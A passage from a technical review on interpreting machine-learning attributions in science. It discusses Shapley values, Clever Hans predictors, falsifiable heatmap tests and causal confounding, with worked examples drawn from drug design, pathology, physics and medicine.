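Agreement needs the same scrutiny. Random forests gave almost identical lists whether they used the species' shares, the logarithms of those shares, or their arcsine square roots. For each species, all three versions put the patients in the same order, and a decision tree splits patients by order alone. The three forests were therefore nearly the same model, so their agreement does little to show that the result is robust.

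*From Prediction to Mechanism* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on plants and their microbes, cites the benchmark in a slightly altered form. It correctly reports the overlap of about 50%, but states that models with only the 10 to 25 top-ranked species often matched models with all of them. In the original, the numbers were 10 for recent antibiotic use, 25 for depression and 75 for obesity, all from a single Estonian cohort and presence-absence data. Accuracy fell when Karwowska and colleagues added more species. Deng and colleagues take the drop as a sign that some highly ranked species are redundant or artefacts of the model, whereas Karwowska and colleagues attribute it to overfitting in small samples. If overfitting is the cause, the drop is not evidence against the added species, which may well be associated with the disease.

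Karwowska and colleagues suggest looking for several sets of species that predict equally well, instead of presenting one list as the answer. Another option is to report quantities that good models have to agree on. Suppose two species always occur together, and SHAP ranks them in opposite orders for two models that give the same output for every real patient. The average output among patients who carry a species depends only on real patients, so it is the same for both models and both species. The data therefore support only a tie between the two species, and only an experiment that separates them could break it.

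## Interpreting an explanation in domain terms

Suppose a biologist finds that a species of gut bacteria is associated with a disease. The bacteria might inflame the gut, or they might thrive in a gut that is already inflamed or in patients who take a certain drug. All three possibilities fit the same data, so interpreting the result takes outside knowledge and usually another experiment.

### From scores to a hypothesis

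The scores have to refer to something the science has a name for. An image model's scores are for pixels, which aren't named like the columns of a table, so somebody has to recognise what the high-scoring pixels show. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* describes heatmaps for a model that predicts whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors. Stroma, the connective tissue around a tumour, was important for recognising tumours with receptors, while invading immune cells pointed to tumours without them. The review adds that a larger study must still confirm these observations.

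Boge and Mosig analyse in detail a study of drug molecules by Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath. Most of the molecules acted on one protein in the body, but some acted on two, which can be useful in a drug. The researchers trained random forests to tell the two groups apart. Each feature recorded whether a molecule contained certain atoms with certain bonds. For every molecule that acted on two proteins, the researchers used Shapley values to pick the most relevant features. They then took the features that recurred most often across these molecules and marked them on the structural formulas.

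In several cases the marked atoms formed a fragment that chemists could recognise, such as caffeine. The models misclassified almost all of the few single-protein molecules that contained caffeine, which is good evidence that they relied on it.

So far this is a claim about the models. Combined with background knowledge of how a molecule's structure affects its activity, it suggests the chemical hypothesis that the caffeine fragment enables these molecules to act on both proteins. Alternatively, the result could be an artefact of the method, or something else about these molecules could be responsible. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study in which a different group of caffeine compounds acted on both monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection between caffeine and the double activity was the only reasonable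 explanation left.

Boge and Mosig call the connection between caffeine and the compounds' activity causal, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for a connection. The compounds in the 2008 study all consisted of caffeine with a long side chain attached. Without a comparison to the same side chain on a different fragment, we can't tell how much of the activity is due to caffeine. The misclassified molecules also contain caffeine, yet they count as acting on only one protein. Either caffeine is not enough by itself or nobody had tested those molecules on the other protein. Boge and Mosig themselves suggest stronger tests, such as altering the fragment or comparing a varied group of molecules that contain caffeine with a varied group that don't.

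The hypothesis also has a limited scope. In an earlier study, Feldmann and Bajorath trained models on one pair of proteins and tested them on another, and the models typically did no better than guessing. An interpretation of the scores therefore has to specify the pair of proteins it applies to.

### Bajorath's three questions

The 2025 article by Bajorath puts such cases into a general framework. According to the Lamarr Institute's *AI in the Natural Sciences*, a statement from the research institute where he leads the life sciences area, he separates three questions:

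- What features does the model use to make its prediction?
- How do people assess these features in a scientific context?
- Can an experiment confirm a causal relationship?

Shapley values address the first question about caffeine, and a chemist's judgement addresses the second. The third remains partly open.

Bajorath wants scientists to ask, before anyone pays for an experiment, whether the highlighted feature could plausibly be responsible for the property of interest or is more likely an artefact. The University of Bonn's *AI in the natural sciences* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises cars in photographs by their roof antennas and so might also classify a radio as a car. Anyone familiar with cars would see that the antenna is a poor criterion, but an alien would not. Scientists are often in the alien's position because they use these models to find patterns that people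 have not noticed.

The check is therefore least reliable where a discovery would be most valuable. A feature that looks irrelevant may be an artefact, or it may be the first sign of an unknown mechanism. The check is still a sensible way to decide which experiments to do first, since making and testing new molecules is slow and expensive, but passing it should not count as a result.

To answer the third question, Bajorath proposes synthesising the suggested molecule and others that share the highlighted fragment. Testing the suggested molecule alone would show only whether the prediction was right. If the fragment is responsible for the activity, other molecules that contain it should tend to be active too, and altering it should weaken the activity.

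Bajorath also distinguishes between models built on a sound scientific rationale and models built on data patterns alone, a distinction he calls model duality. In drug design, a model that uses a protein's three-dimensional structure has a strong rationale, because a drug has to fit into the protein physically. A model that uses only the protein's amino acid sequence has a weaker rationale, because few of the amino acids take part in binding. According to the Lamarr Institute, Bajorath holds that only models with a scientific rationale can reliably support hypotheses, the exploration of causes and the design of experiments.

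The distinction helps us judge how much to expect from a model before examining it. But a good rationale shows only that the data contain relevant information, and a model may use something else in the same data. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) describes a well-known example in which researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. The rationale was excellent, since doctors routinely diagnose pneumonia from X-rays. However, the network learned to recognise traces of an emergency-room device, because pneumonia was much more common among patients scanned there.

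### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the right answers with his hoof by responding to small, unconscious movements of the people questioning him. A Clever Hans predictor likewise performs well because of features that have little to do with the task.

Roth and Bajorath (2025), in *Unraveling learning characteristics of transformer models for molecular design*, measured this effect in drug design. They studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These transformers take a protein's amino acid sequence and produce a molecule that should bind to the protein, both written as text. A chemist who sees one return a known drug might conclude that it has recognised the part of the sequence where the drug binds.

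But the model may simply have memorised the compound. Some compounds bind to several proteins, so the same compound can appear in the training data with one protein and in the test data with another. Roth and Bajorath found that 96% of the compounds their model correctly reproduced had appeared in the training data with a different protein. When they removed this overlap, the model no longer reproduced any test compound exactly. It also failed almost completely when they kept whole families of related proteins out of the training data.

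Roth and Bajorath then scrambled parts of the protein sequences. The models needed roughly 60% of the original sequence to work, but it hardly mattered which 60%. In twelve tests, they masked either a known binding site or a stretch of sequence typical of the protein family, and compared the result with masking equally many amino acids at random positions. Nine tests showed no significant difference. In one of the other three, the model reproduced more compounds with the important stretch masked than with random positions masked. The other two differences did not recur when the same stretches were masked another way. The smallest p-value was 0.0055, which would not be significant after a standard correction for twelve tests (0.05/12 ≈ 0.004).

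Roth and Bajorath do not reject sequence-based drug design. Very similar proteins often bind similar compounds, so a model that exploits similarity may be useful for a protein with well-studied relatives. But the results rule out the interpretation that these models succeeded because they had learned how the compounds bind. Test accuracy could not have ruled this out, because the compounds were correct whether or not the models had learned it.

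### Interpretations that an experiment can refute

Boge and Mosig propose a general rule for such cases. An interpretation should predict something its rivals don't, so that a further experiment can count against it. They compare untested interpretations to the "just so stories" that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised in evolutionary biology. With enough effort, a biologist could invent a useful purpose for any trait, so inventing one proved little.

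In their main example, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water under his microscope. A vital force in living matter could have explained the movement. Brown then tried inanimate particles, and they moved too, which a vital force could not explain.

Boge and Mosig make the idea precise with a measure of explanatory power by Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger. Let H be a hypothesis and E a new piece of evidence. Given what is already known, the power of H to explain E is

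[ P(H | E) − P(H | not E) ] / [ P(H | E) + P(H | not E) ]

The measure runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when H explains E perfectly, 0 when H is irrelevant to E, and −1 when H perfectly explains the absence of E. In a good test, H has explanatory power close to 1 for the outcome E, and its rival has explanatory power close to 1 for the absence of E.

An expert's approval is a weak test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a network highlights part of a tissue image either because it has found a tumour (H) or because it responds to bright pixels, and both are equally likely at first. A pathologist would find the highlighted area convincing 90% of the time if H is true and 80% of the time if the network responds to brightness, because bright areas often lie in or near tumours. Approval then raises the probability of H only from 50% to 53%, and H's explanatory power for the approval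 is 0.23. Now suppose a chemical stain would match the highlighted area 90% of the time if H is true and 10% of the time otherwise. A match raises the probability of H from 50% to 90%, and H's explanatory power for the match is 0.8.

Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues, in *A Framework for Falsifiable Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, had already turned this kind of testing into a formal definition. Their model produces two things from an input x:

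f(x) = (y, h)

Here y is the usual classification and h is something a person can examine, such as a heatmap. They define an explanation as a falsifiable hypothesis that connects h with the physical sample from which x came, which this report calls an interpretation. The reference to the sample is important because a scientist can check a hypothesis about the image only against that same image, whereas a hypothesis about the tissue can predict the results of a different experiment on that tissue.

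### Checking a heatmap against stained tissue

Schuhmacher and colleagues applied the framework to 100 tissue samples from patients with colorectal cancer and 100 samples without tumours. They scanned thin slices with an infrared microscope, which measured 427 wavelengths at every pixel. They trained the network with labels that indicated whether an image was cancerous but not which pixels showed the tumour.

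The network first computes an activation map, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and then classifies the image from the map alone. Training penalised any activation in cancer-free images. In cancerous images, it gave the greatest reward for activating between 5% and 95% of the tissue, which discouraged the network from marking everything. The map was therefore likely to highlight whatever occurred only in cancerous samples. Schuhmacher and colleagues hypothesised that this was tumour and associated tissue.

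Infrared scanning leaves a slice unchanged, so they could stain the same slices afterwards with hematoxylin and eosin, the standard dyes in pathology. A pathologist marked the tumour-associated regions on three stained slices. The researchers compared these regions (B) with the activated regions (A) by means of the Dice score:

Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / ( |A| + |B| )

The score is 0 if the regions don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. All three slices scored above 0.5, and the activated regions consistently lay inside the marked ones.

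Schuhmacher and colleagues call this good agreement, but if A lies entirely inside B, a Dice score of 0.5 means that A is only a third the size of B. The network therefore rarely marked healthy tissue, but it may have missed up to two thirds of the tumour-associated tissue. The researchers partly blame the quality of the stained images, which made precise marking difficult. The pathologist also marked the regions broadly, including immune cells and connective tissue, which made it easier for the activated regions to fall inside.

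Unlike most interpretations of heatmaps, this one was put to a test it could have failed. If the network had responded to bright spots scattered across healthy and diseased tissue, the stain would have revealed it. Still, three slices are few, and a stricter test would have stated beforehand what score would refute the hypothesis. The second experiment was also not fully independent, because a pathologist had roughly chosen the training regions using the same kind of staining. Schuhmacher and colleagues suggest cutting out the activated areas with a laser and sequencing their DNA, which would be a more independent test. If the hypothesis is right, these areas should contain more mutations than the rest of the slice.

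They also trained a version of the network on ordinary stained images and compared it with layer-wise relevance propagation applied to a standard network. The average Dice scores were 0.58 and 0.54, respectively, so building the map into the model helped only slightly here. A heatmap made after training could therefore be the starting point for the same kind of hypothesis.

### When the heatmap matches the textbook

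Readers of the tumour study learned about a network, since pathologists already knew what a tumour was. A second case from pathology comes closer to addressing the disease itself. In some colorectal tumours, faulty repair genes let errors build up in microsatellites, which are short, repeated stretches of DNA. Doctors want to identify these unstable tumours because the instability helps predict whether immune therapy will work.

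Wagner and colleagues trained a network that identifies unstable tumours from tissue images accurately enough for clinical use. It produces eight heatmaps for each image. One highlighted regions rich in mucus, which researchers already associated with instability, and the others also fitted the known mechanism. Boge and Mosig argue that this agreement did not test the mechanism. The researchers needed the mechanism to interpret the heatmaps, so they could not also use the heatmaps as new evidence for it. A heatmap would have been more informative about the disease if it had highlighted something the accepted account leaves out.

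The agreement adds almost nothing to what is known about cancer, but it is more useful for auditing the model. If the heatmaps had highlighted a hospital's ink marks on the slides, the researchers would have had good reason to distrust the network. The agreement is therefore evidence against one kind of Clever Hans predictor.

Niehues and colleagues obtained similar heatmaps with another network. For unstable tumours, the heatmaps highlighted poorly formed glands and connective tissue containing immune cells. Boge and Mosig (2024) list ways to test this interpretation, such as staining for particular immune cells or analysing gene activity in the highlighted regions. They found that researchers had mostly not done such tests in the pathology studies they reviewed.

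Staining could show that the highlighted regions contain immune cells, but the network might still be responding to the glands next to them. To find out which it responds to, a researcher has to change the network's input.

### Adding and removing known quantities

The particle-physics tests mentioned earlier do this. A detector records low-level measurements of each collision, such as the energies and momenta of the particles that come out. Physicists use these to calculate high-level quantities, such as the mass of a particle that decayed too quickly to observe.

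Older, shallow networks needed physicists' high-level quantities to separate signal from background collisions well. *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning* (Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson, 2014) showed that deep networks could do this without them. According to *Deep Learning and its Application to LHC Physics* (2018), deep networks given only the low-level measurements beat shallow networks that were also given the high-level quantities.

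The small gain from adding those quantities to a deep network could mean that the network already computes them or that they are useless. Removing a quantity distinguishes the two cases, but deleting its column isn't enough, because the network could recalculate it from the other measurements. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, solve this with data planing. They weight each collision so that the quantity has the same flat distribution in signal and background collisions and no longer helps to separate them. They then train new networks on the weighted data and use the drop in performance to measure how much the quantity contributed.

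The blood test example shows how the two tests work together. Suppose a user suspects that the model relies on the corrected reading, G − 0.4·C. Adding the corrected reading as a third feature would not improve the best possible prediction. If the user then weighted the patients so that the corrected reading had the same distribution with and without diabetes, no model using G and C could predict diabetes better than chance. The corrected reading therefore contains everything that G and C reveal about diabetes. These results support the interpretation that the model corrects for breakfast much more strongly than two attribution scores would.

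*Jet-Images* (2015) uses weights for the opposite purpose, to test whether a network has learned anything beyond the known quantities that describe jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The study trains its networks on unweighted data and applies the weights only during evaluation. The weights make jet mass and two other standard quantities useless for telling the classes apart, so any remaining ability to separate the jets must come from other information. Because the weighted jets no longer resemble a realistic sample, the study repeats the comparison on a narrow selection of jets where the standard quantities vary little.

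These tests require the physicist to think of the quantity first. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish between verifying that a model has learned a concept the physicist already has in mind and discovering a concept the physicist doesn't. Adding and removing quantities is mainly a way of verifying. *Jet-Images* can show that something remains to be discovered, but not what it is.

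### Plausible stories and real discoveries

Most scientists who interpret an attribution have no such test and rely on whether the result makes sense to them. *DREAMER-S* illustrates the risk of doing so. The study trained a network on infrared images to distinguish a colorectal tumour that responds to chemotherapy from one that resists it. SHAP highlighted parts of the spectrum that belong to nucleic acids, lipids and proteins. From this, the study infers that the classification relied on biochemically relevant features rather than arbitrary patterns.

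All tissue contains nucleic acids, lipids and proteins, so almost any highlighted part of the spectrum could have been given a plausible biochemical label. The study also used only one tumour line of each kind. Two tumours from different patients differ in many ways, and any lasting difference would separate them equally well, whether or not it affects the response to chemotherapy. The study reports further checks on the biological relevance of the highlighted spectra, but connecting them to the response to chemotherapy would take many more tumours of both kinds.

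Boge and Mosig object to the general practice of letting experts judge explanations. They argue that science doesn't treat an expert's opinion as the final test of a hypothesis, and that medical AI should not have a lower standard. In *AI4X Roadmap*, Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025) likewise warn of "illusionary explanations", which arise when researchers assume without checking that an explanation method's output is accurate and reproducible.

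Expertise is still necessary. It took chemists to recognise caffeine in a set of marked atoms, and an expert is the person most likely to think of a rival explanation or a decisive test. But if the expert's sense of plausibility replaces the test, a wrong interpretation that fits what the field already believes is more likely to be accepted than a correct one that doesn't.

An unexpected attribution can lead to a discovery. In 2021, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict a property of knots called the signature from a list of geometric measurements. Gradients showed that three of the measurements mattered most, though nobody had known of a close connection between them and the signature. The mathematicians combined the three into a new quantity and conjectured a formula linking it to the signature. They found counterexamples to the first version, then proved a corrected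 one.

In this case, the attribution suggested the idea and the proof established that it was true. The first conjecture failed even though it had fitted the data well. The caffeine result is a more modest success, because the attribution led the researchers back to a confirming study published more than a decade earlier. We can't estimate from these cases how often an unexpected attribution turns out to be right, because people seldom publish the ones that led nowhere. But the cases do show that discarding every surprising result as an artefact would be as serious a mistake as believing every plausible one.

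### Who interprets, and what they assume

Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, bases a research programme on surprising results. A scientist trains a model that predicts better than existing methods, then uses an explanation method to find out which data the model relied on. Mengaldo calls this the "machine view". Experts compare it with what their field believes and look for a reason for any differences. In his two examples, cardiologists examine which parts of a heart trace led a network to diagnose a disease, and meteorologists examine which weather data led a network to predict an extreme event for the next day.

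Mengaldo requires the machine view to be accurate, reproducible and understandable. He also suggests that large language models could interpret it, alongside the experts or in their place, but he doesn't report a trial of this. The proposal has some appeal because a language model can draw on far more literature than any cardiologist and could quickly list rival hypotheses and experiments to distinguish between them. But it could just as quickly produce a convincing interpretation of any heatmap, including one from a network with random weights. A more capable interpreter, human or artificial, would probably suggest better hypotheses, but it would still need new evidence to choose between them. If language models make interpretations easy to produce, running the experiments becomes the slow step, and a plausibility check by the same language model would do little to speed it up.

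The programme also rests on Mengaldo's explicit assumption that the model has learned something useful about the phenomenon. He says this amounts to having a causal model that performs a scientific task about as well as the best existing methods, or better. In his two examples, he deems the networks causal for the sake of illustration.

Good performance does not make a model causal. The best possible predictor for the blood test can satisfy all three of Mengaldo's requirements, and a doctor who sees its negative score for carbohydrate, a suppressor variable, could still look for a protective effect that doesn't exist. Mengaldo concedes the general point later in the article, warning that the patterns may be spurious and lead scientists to pursue wrong answers.

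The chapter on explainable AI in the *AI4X Roadmap* revises the scheme by listing causality as a fourth requirement, next to accuracy, reproducibility and understandability. Dale and colleagues warn there that without causality, even stable, reproducible explanations can mislead. Requiring causality is better than assuming it, but checking it takes an experiment or assumptions about what causes what in the world. A researcher can check the other three requirements by running the model again and showing the results to colleagues.

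## Causal claims about the world

The claim that changing one real thing would change another can be false even if the change affects a model's output. Suppose a patient with diabetes has eaten 60 grams of carbohydrate and has a glucose reading of 149, so the model in the blood-test example returns 99.8%. An insulin injection then lowers the reading by 40, and the output falls below 0.01%, but the patient still has diabetes.

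In symbols, P(Y = 1 | G = g) rises with g, while P(Y = 1 | do(G = g)) is 15% for every g, because the disease raises glucose and not the reverse. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a teacher who estimates how long students studied from their grades. If grades depend on study time, the estimate can work, but giving a student extra points won't change the hours studied. An effect can be as useful for prediction as a cause, so accurate prediction does not show which of the two a variable is. Under Raskutti and colleagues' definitions, glucose in the blood test is causally irrelevant to diabetes but relevant in every other sense they distinguish.

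This makes it risky to treat a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have changed the output, as advice. Take a patient with a breakfast of 60 grams and a reading of 140, for whom the output is 94%. Under the clinic's rule, a reading of 133 would not have led to a diagnosis of diabetes. The patient could avoid the diagnosis by lowering the reading to 133 with a drug that reduces glucose for a few hours, or by writing 77 grams on the form instead of 60, but neither would change the disease.

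Martin and Haufe mention several methods that use a causal graph to keep counterfactuals consistent with how the world works. These methods can rule out impossible changes, but the insulin injection is possible and still would not cure anyone. A counterfactual is good advice only if the suggested change also affects the target.

### Confounding in numbers

When the feature comes before the target, as a treatment comes before its outcome, the usual obstacle is confounding. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same infection, half of them mildly and half severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 20% of the mild patients and 80% of the severe ones, with these results:

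| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% of 400 die | 5% of 100 die |
| Severe | 50% of 100 die | 40% of 400 die |
| All | 18% of 500 die | 33% of 500 die |

The drug lowers the death rate among both mild and severe patients. The last row shows a higher overall death rate for treated patients because 80% of them were severely ill, compared with 20% of the untreated. Someone who saw only that row would wrongly conclude that the drug kills people. Severity is a confounder, since it makes both treatment and death more likely.

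To remove its influence, we ask what would happen if every patient received the drug, and then what would happen if nobody did. With T for treatment and S for severity, the calculation is

P(death | do(T = t)) = Σ P(death | T = t, S = s) · P(S = s)

where the sum runs over the two levels of severity. It gives

everyone treated: ½·5% + ½·40% = 22.5%

nobody treated: ½·10% + ½·50% = 30%

The drug therefore prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients. The misleading figure of 33% comes from the same two death rates, 5% and 40%, weighted by the shares of mild and severe cases among the *treated* patients: 0.2·5% + 0.8·40% = 33%. Adjustment uses the shares among all patients instead.

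The result is the drug's effect only if severity was the only confounder. If the doctors also preferred to treat younger patients, some of the drug's apparent benefit would still be due to the patients' age.

### When a partial dependence plot shows an effect

A model trained on enough of these records, with treatment and severity as features, would return the four death rates, one for each combination of treatment and severity. An analyst draws the model's partial dependence plot for treatment by entering "treated" for all 1,000 patients and averaging the outputs, then doing the same with "untreated". The averages are 22.5% and 30%, exactly the same as the adjusted figures.

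Zhao and Hastie explain why this happens. The partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001 to visualise opaque models, has the same formula as the adjustment Judea Pearl published in 1993. An M-plot, which averages the outputs for patients who actually had each treatment, would show 33% and 18%. The M-plot was the better choice for finding associations in Example A, but it would be the wrong choice for deciding on a treatment.

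The plot shows a causal effect only if the other features satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion:

- None of them is an effect of the feature being studied.
- Together they block every back-door path, which is a path between the feature and the target that begins with an arrow pointing into the feature.

Holding a confounder fixed blocks the path that runs through it. The model must also be accurate, and the data must include both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, there would be no records of severe patients without the drug, so the model's 50% would be a guess.

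Neither feature in the blood test meets the criterion. Breakfast fails the first condition because glucose is an effect of breakfast. Glucose fails the second because the arrow from diabetes into glucose is a back-door path that nothing can block. The ideal predictor's partial dependence is 5.9% at a breakfast of 110 grams and 56% at a glucose reading of 135, but the probability of diabetes under either intervention is 15%.

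Zhao and Hastie apply the method to data on 506 areas around Boston to study how air pollution affects house prices. They assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that these features account for all the confounding. Their plots suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides up to about 0.67 parts per ten million and then drop. Confounding by an unrecorded variable could also produce the drop, so they don't claim that it is causal.

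### Adding a mediator or a collider

Adding every available feature to a model can make a correct causal estimate wrong, even if it improves the predictions. Analysts who worry about confounding are often tempted to do this.

A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. Suppose the drug saves lives only by reducing inflammation, and the hospital also records each patient's inflammation on the following day. Once a model has this measurement and the severity, adding treatment does not improve its predictions of who will die. The partial dependence plot for treatment becomes a flat line at 25.5%, the overall death rate, and the drug seems useless.

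The flat line correctly shows that the drug has no *direct* effect, meaning one that bypasses inflammation. Its total effect is still to prevent 7.5 deaths per 100 patients. Zhao and Hastie find a similar contrast in the Boston data. Houses far from the main employment centres tend to cost more. Distance can affect prices through other features such as crime, which may be higher in the city. When the model holds those features fixed, being closer *raises* the price, though the effect is substantial only very near the centres. A family deciding whether to pay extra for a short commute may therefore need a different estimate from a planner deciding where to build.

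A collider causes the opposite problem by creating an association unrelated to the effect. Suppose a committee reviews the records of every patient who dies, half of the treated patients who survive, and none of the untreated survivors. The review is a common effect of treatment and death. Adding a column for whether a patient's record was reviewed makes the model more accurate, since every patient without a review survived. But the partial dependence plot for treatment now shows deaths falling from 42% to 20%, about three times the true benefit. The plot exaggerates the benefit because all the untreated patients with a review died, while some of the treated ones survived.

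Adjusting only for variables recorded before treatment would prevent both mistakes, but this rule is incomplete. Zhao and Hastie draw a graph in which one variable is both a confounder and a common effect of two other variables. Omitting it leaves the confounding in place, but adjusting for it alone opens a new path between the feature and the target. The analyst also has to adjust for one of the other two variables, and can't know this without the graph.

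### Why one model gives several kinds of effect

A model with the right features for estimating one effect may not give the same kind of effect for its other features. In the hospital example, the model estimates the total effect of treatment but not of severity. With treatment held fixed, severe illness raises the death rate by 40 percentage points among untreated patients and by 35 among treated ones. But severely ill patients are more likely to get the drug. Overall, 42% of them die, compared with 9% of mild patients, so the total effect of severity is only 33 points.

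In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) describe the mistake of reading all of a model's coefficients in the same way. They named it after the table in which medical papers usually list the coefficients. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, adjusted for smoking and age. They assume that age affects smoking, and that both affect HIV infection and stroke. The coefficient for HIV is then a total effect. The coefficient for smoking excludes any effect that smoking has by making HIV infection more likely, and the coefficient for age excludes the effects that pass through smoking or HIV.

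They then add an unmeasured factor that affects both smoking and stroke. The estimate for HIV remains correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the path from the unmeasured factor to HIV. The coefficient for smoking is now confounded, and the one for age is biased because the model adjusts for smoking, which is a common effect of age and the unmeasured factor. A model can therefore give a correct estimate for the feature it was built to study and biased estimates for every other feature in the table.

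More data would not help, because a single model applies the same adjustments to all its variables, as *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out. Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, compare two models for blood clots in cancer patients. A study designed to predict the clots started with twenty candidate features and kept two, the site of the tumour and the level of a protein called D-dimer. D-dimer appears in the blood only after clotting has begun, so it is a good warning sign but not a cause.

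To estimate how much chemotherapy raises the risk of a clot, Arnold and colleagues would instead adjust for age, sex, and the site and size of the tumour. They would leave out platelet count because chemotherapy may act through it. Estimating the effect of a different cause would generally require a different model.

Westreich and Greenland recommend separate models for separate effects, with labels that distinguish direct from total effects. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* is stricter, arguing that the coefficients of the adjustment variables aren't worth reporting at all. Separate models seem better when readers care about several causes, but each model must address confounding separately. A chart of SHAP values for every feature of one model has the same problem as the table. Even if every feature were a cause of the target, the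 chart would show direct and total effects on one scale.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known warning about using a predictive model to make decisions comes from a 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. As Zhao and Hastie recount, one algorithm learned the rule that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. Because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, these patients went straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment.

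Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, calls the level of care a confounder. But the care followed from the asthma, which makes it a mediator:

asthma → intensive care → survival

Because intensive care was a mediator, the rule may have been true. Under the policy at the time, having asthma may really have lowered a patient's risk of death by getting the patient into intensive care. The danger lay in using the prediction to change that policy. If intensive care had been a confounder, the rule would have been a false claim about asthma's effect on the risk of death.

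Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die on an ordinary ward. Of those with asthma, 15% would die there, but they are sent to intensive care, where only 5% die. The records therefore show death rates of 5% with asthma and 10% without. If a hospital used the model to keep low-risk patients out of intensive care, the death rate among its asthma patients would rise from 5% to 15%.

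Adding the level of care as a feature might not be enough to fix the model. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, the records contain none who stayed on an ordinary ward, and the model can't learn the 15% figure. That figure would have to come from hospitals with a different policy or from medical knowledge. A doctor could recognise the danger at once because the rule was easy to read and contradicted what doctors know about asthma. Doctors would probably have been less suspicious of an equally misleading rule about an unfamiliar protein.

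### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Several researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the attribution. Their methods have similar names but are used to answer different questions, as the blood test example shows.

**Asymmetric Shapley values**, by Christopher Frye and colleagues, average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. For the blood test, the only such order is breakfast, then glucose.

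Causal Shapley values, by Tom Heskes and colleagues, still average over every order in which features can be added, but replace conditioning with intervention. The value of a set of features S is the model's expected output when someone sets those features to the patient's values, v(S) = E[f(X) | do(S)].

**do-Shapley values**, by Yonghan Jung and colleagues, use the expected *target* instead, v(S) = E[Y | do(S)].

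**cc-Shapley values**, by Martin and Haufe, treat the feature under study differently from the others, which they call its context. They observe the feature and intervene on the context:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

They average this difference over all possible contexts S with the usual Shapley weights. "cc" stands for "causal context".

For the patient with a breakfast of 110 grams and a reading of 135, the output is 0.149 below the average of 0.150. The methods give these scores:

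| Method | Score of C | Score of G | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, conditional | −0.184 | +0.035 | −0.149 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | −0.149 | −0.149 |
| Causal | −0.28 | +0.13 | −0.15 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +0.035 | +0.035 |

Only the do-Shapley values describe effects on the disease, and they are correctly zero, since neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes. The causal Shapley values describe effects on the model's output. They give breakfast an even larger negative score than the ordinary method does, although breakfast is only a suppressor variable. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) treats "do-Shapley" and "causal Shapley" as two names for one method. The two agree if every feature comes before the target, there is no unmeasured confounding and the model is perfect, but otherwise they can differ widely, as they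 do in the blood test.

A cc-Shapley value measures how informative a feature is about the target, using the causal graph to exclude associations that arise only from holding a collider fixed. It does not measure the feature's effect on the disease. Glucose has a positive score, but lowering it would not cure anyone. Breakfast scores zero because setting the glucose reading from outside, unlike observing it, gives no information about what the patient ate or whether the patient is ill. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature the graph separates from the target scores zero.

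The method also distinguishes the hall lamp from the encrypted message, even though the two produced identical data. Each of the lamp's switches gets a score of 0.25 in absolute value. In the encrypted case, the transmitted message gets 0.25 and the key gets zero.

The cc-Shapley values no longer add up to the change in the prediction. The patient's output fell by 0.149, but the values sum to +0.035. They explain little about why this particular output is so low, because it depends on the breakfast figure. Martin and Haufe accept this deliberately, since treating the feature and its context alike would bring back the spurious score for breakfast. Asymmetric Shapley values avoid the spurious score and still add up, but Martin and Haufe find them inconsistent. A feature X can get a non-zero score if it affects the target through a mediator, but it gets zero if the target affects X through a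 mediator, even though X is associated with the target in both cases.

In a second synthetic example, Martin and Haufe predict diabetes from a fasting glucose reading, average blood sugar and body mass index. A high body mass index makes diabetes more likely, but ordinary Shapley values give it a negative relevance because both sugar measurements are colliders. With cc-Shapley values, its relevance is positive. They also tested the method on real data. For two of the eight proteins measured, the cc-Shapley values stayed closer than the ordinary ones to the protein's own association with the target. This test is less conclusive because nobody knows the correct scores.

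All these methods need a causal graph. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) allows the graph to include unmeasured confounders, provided that the data and the graph together still determine every effect in the calculation. Witter and colleagues prove that it is enough to check this for interventions on one feature at a time. They also save computation by skipping redundant interventions. For example, if X₁ affects the target only through X₃, setting both features has the same effect as setting X₃ alone. None of these methods tests whether the graph is right, and if it is wrong, even an exact calculation gives a wrong answer.

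### Effects on the output and effects on the target

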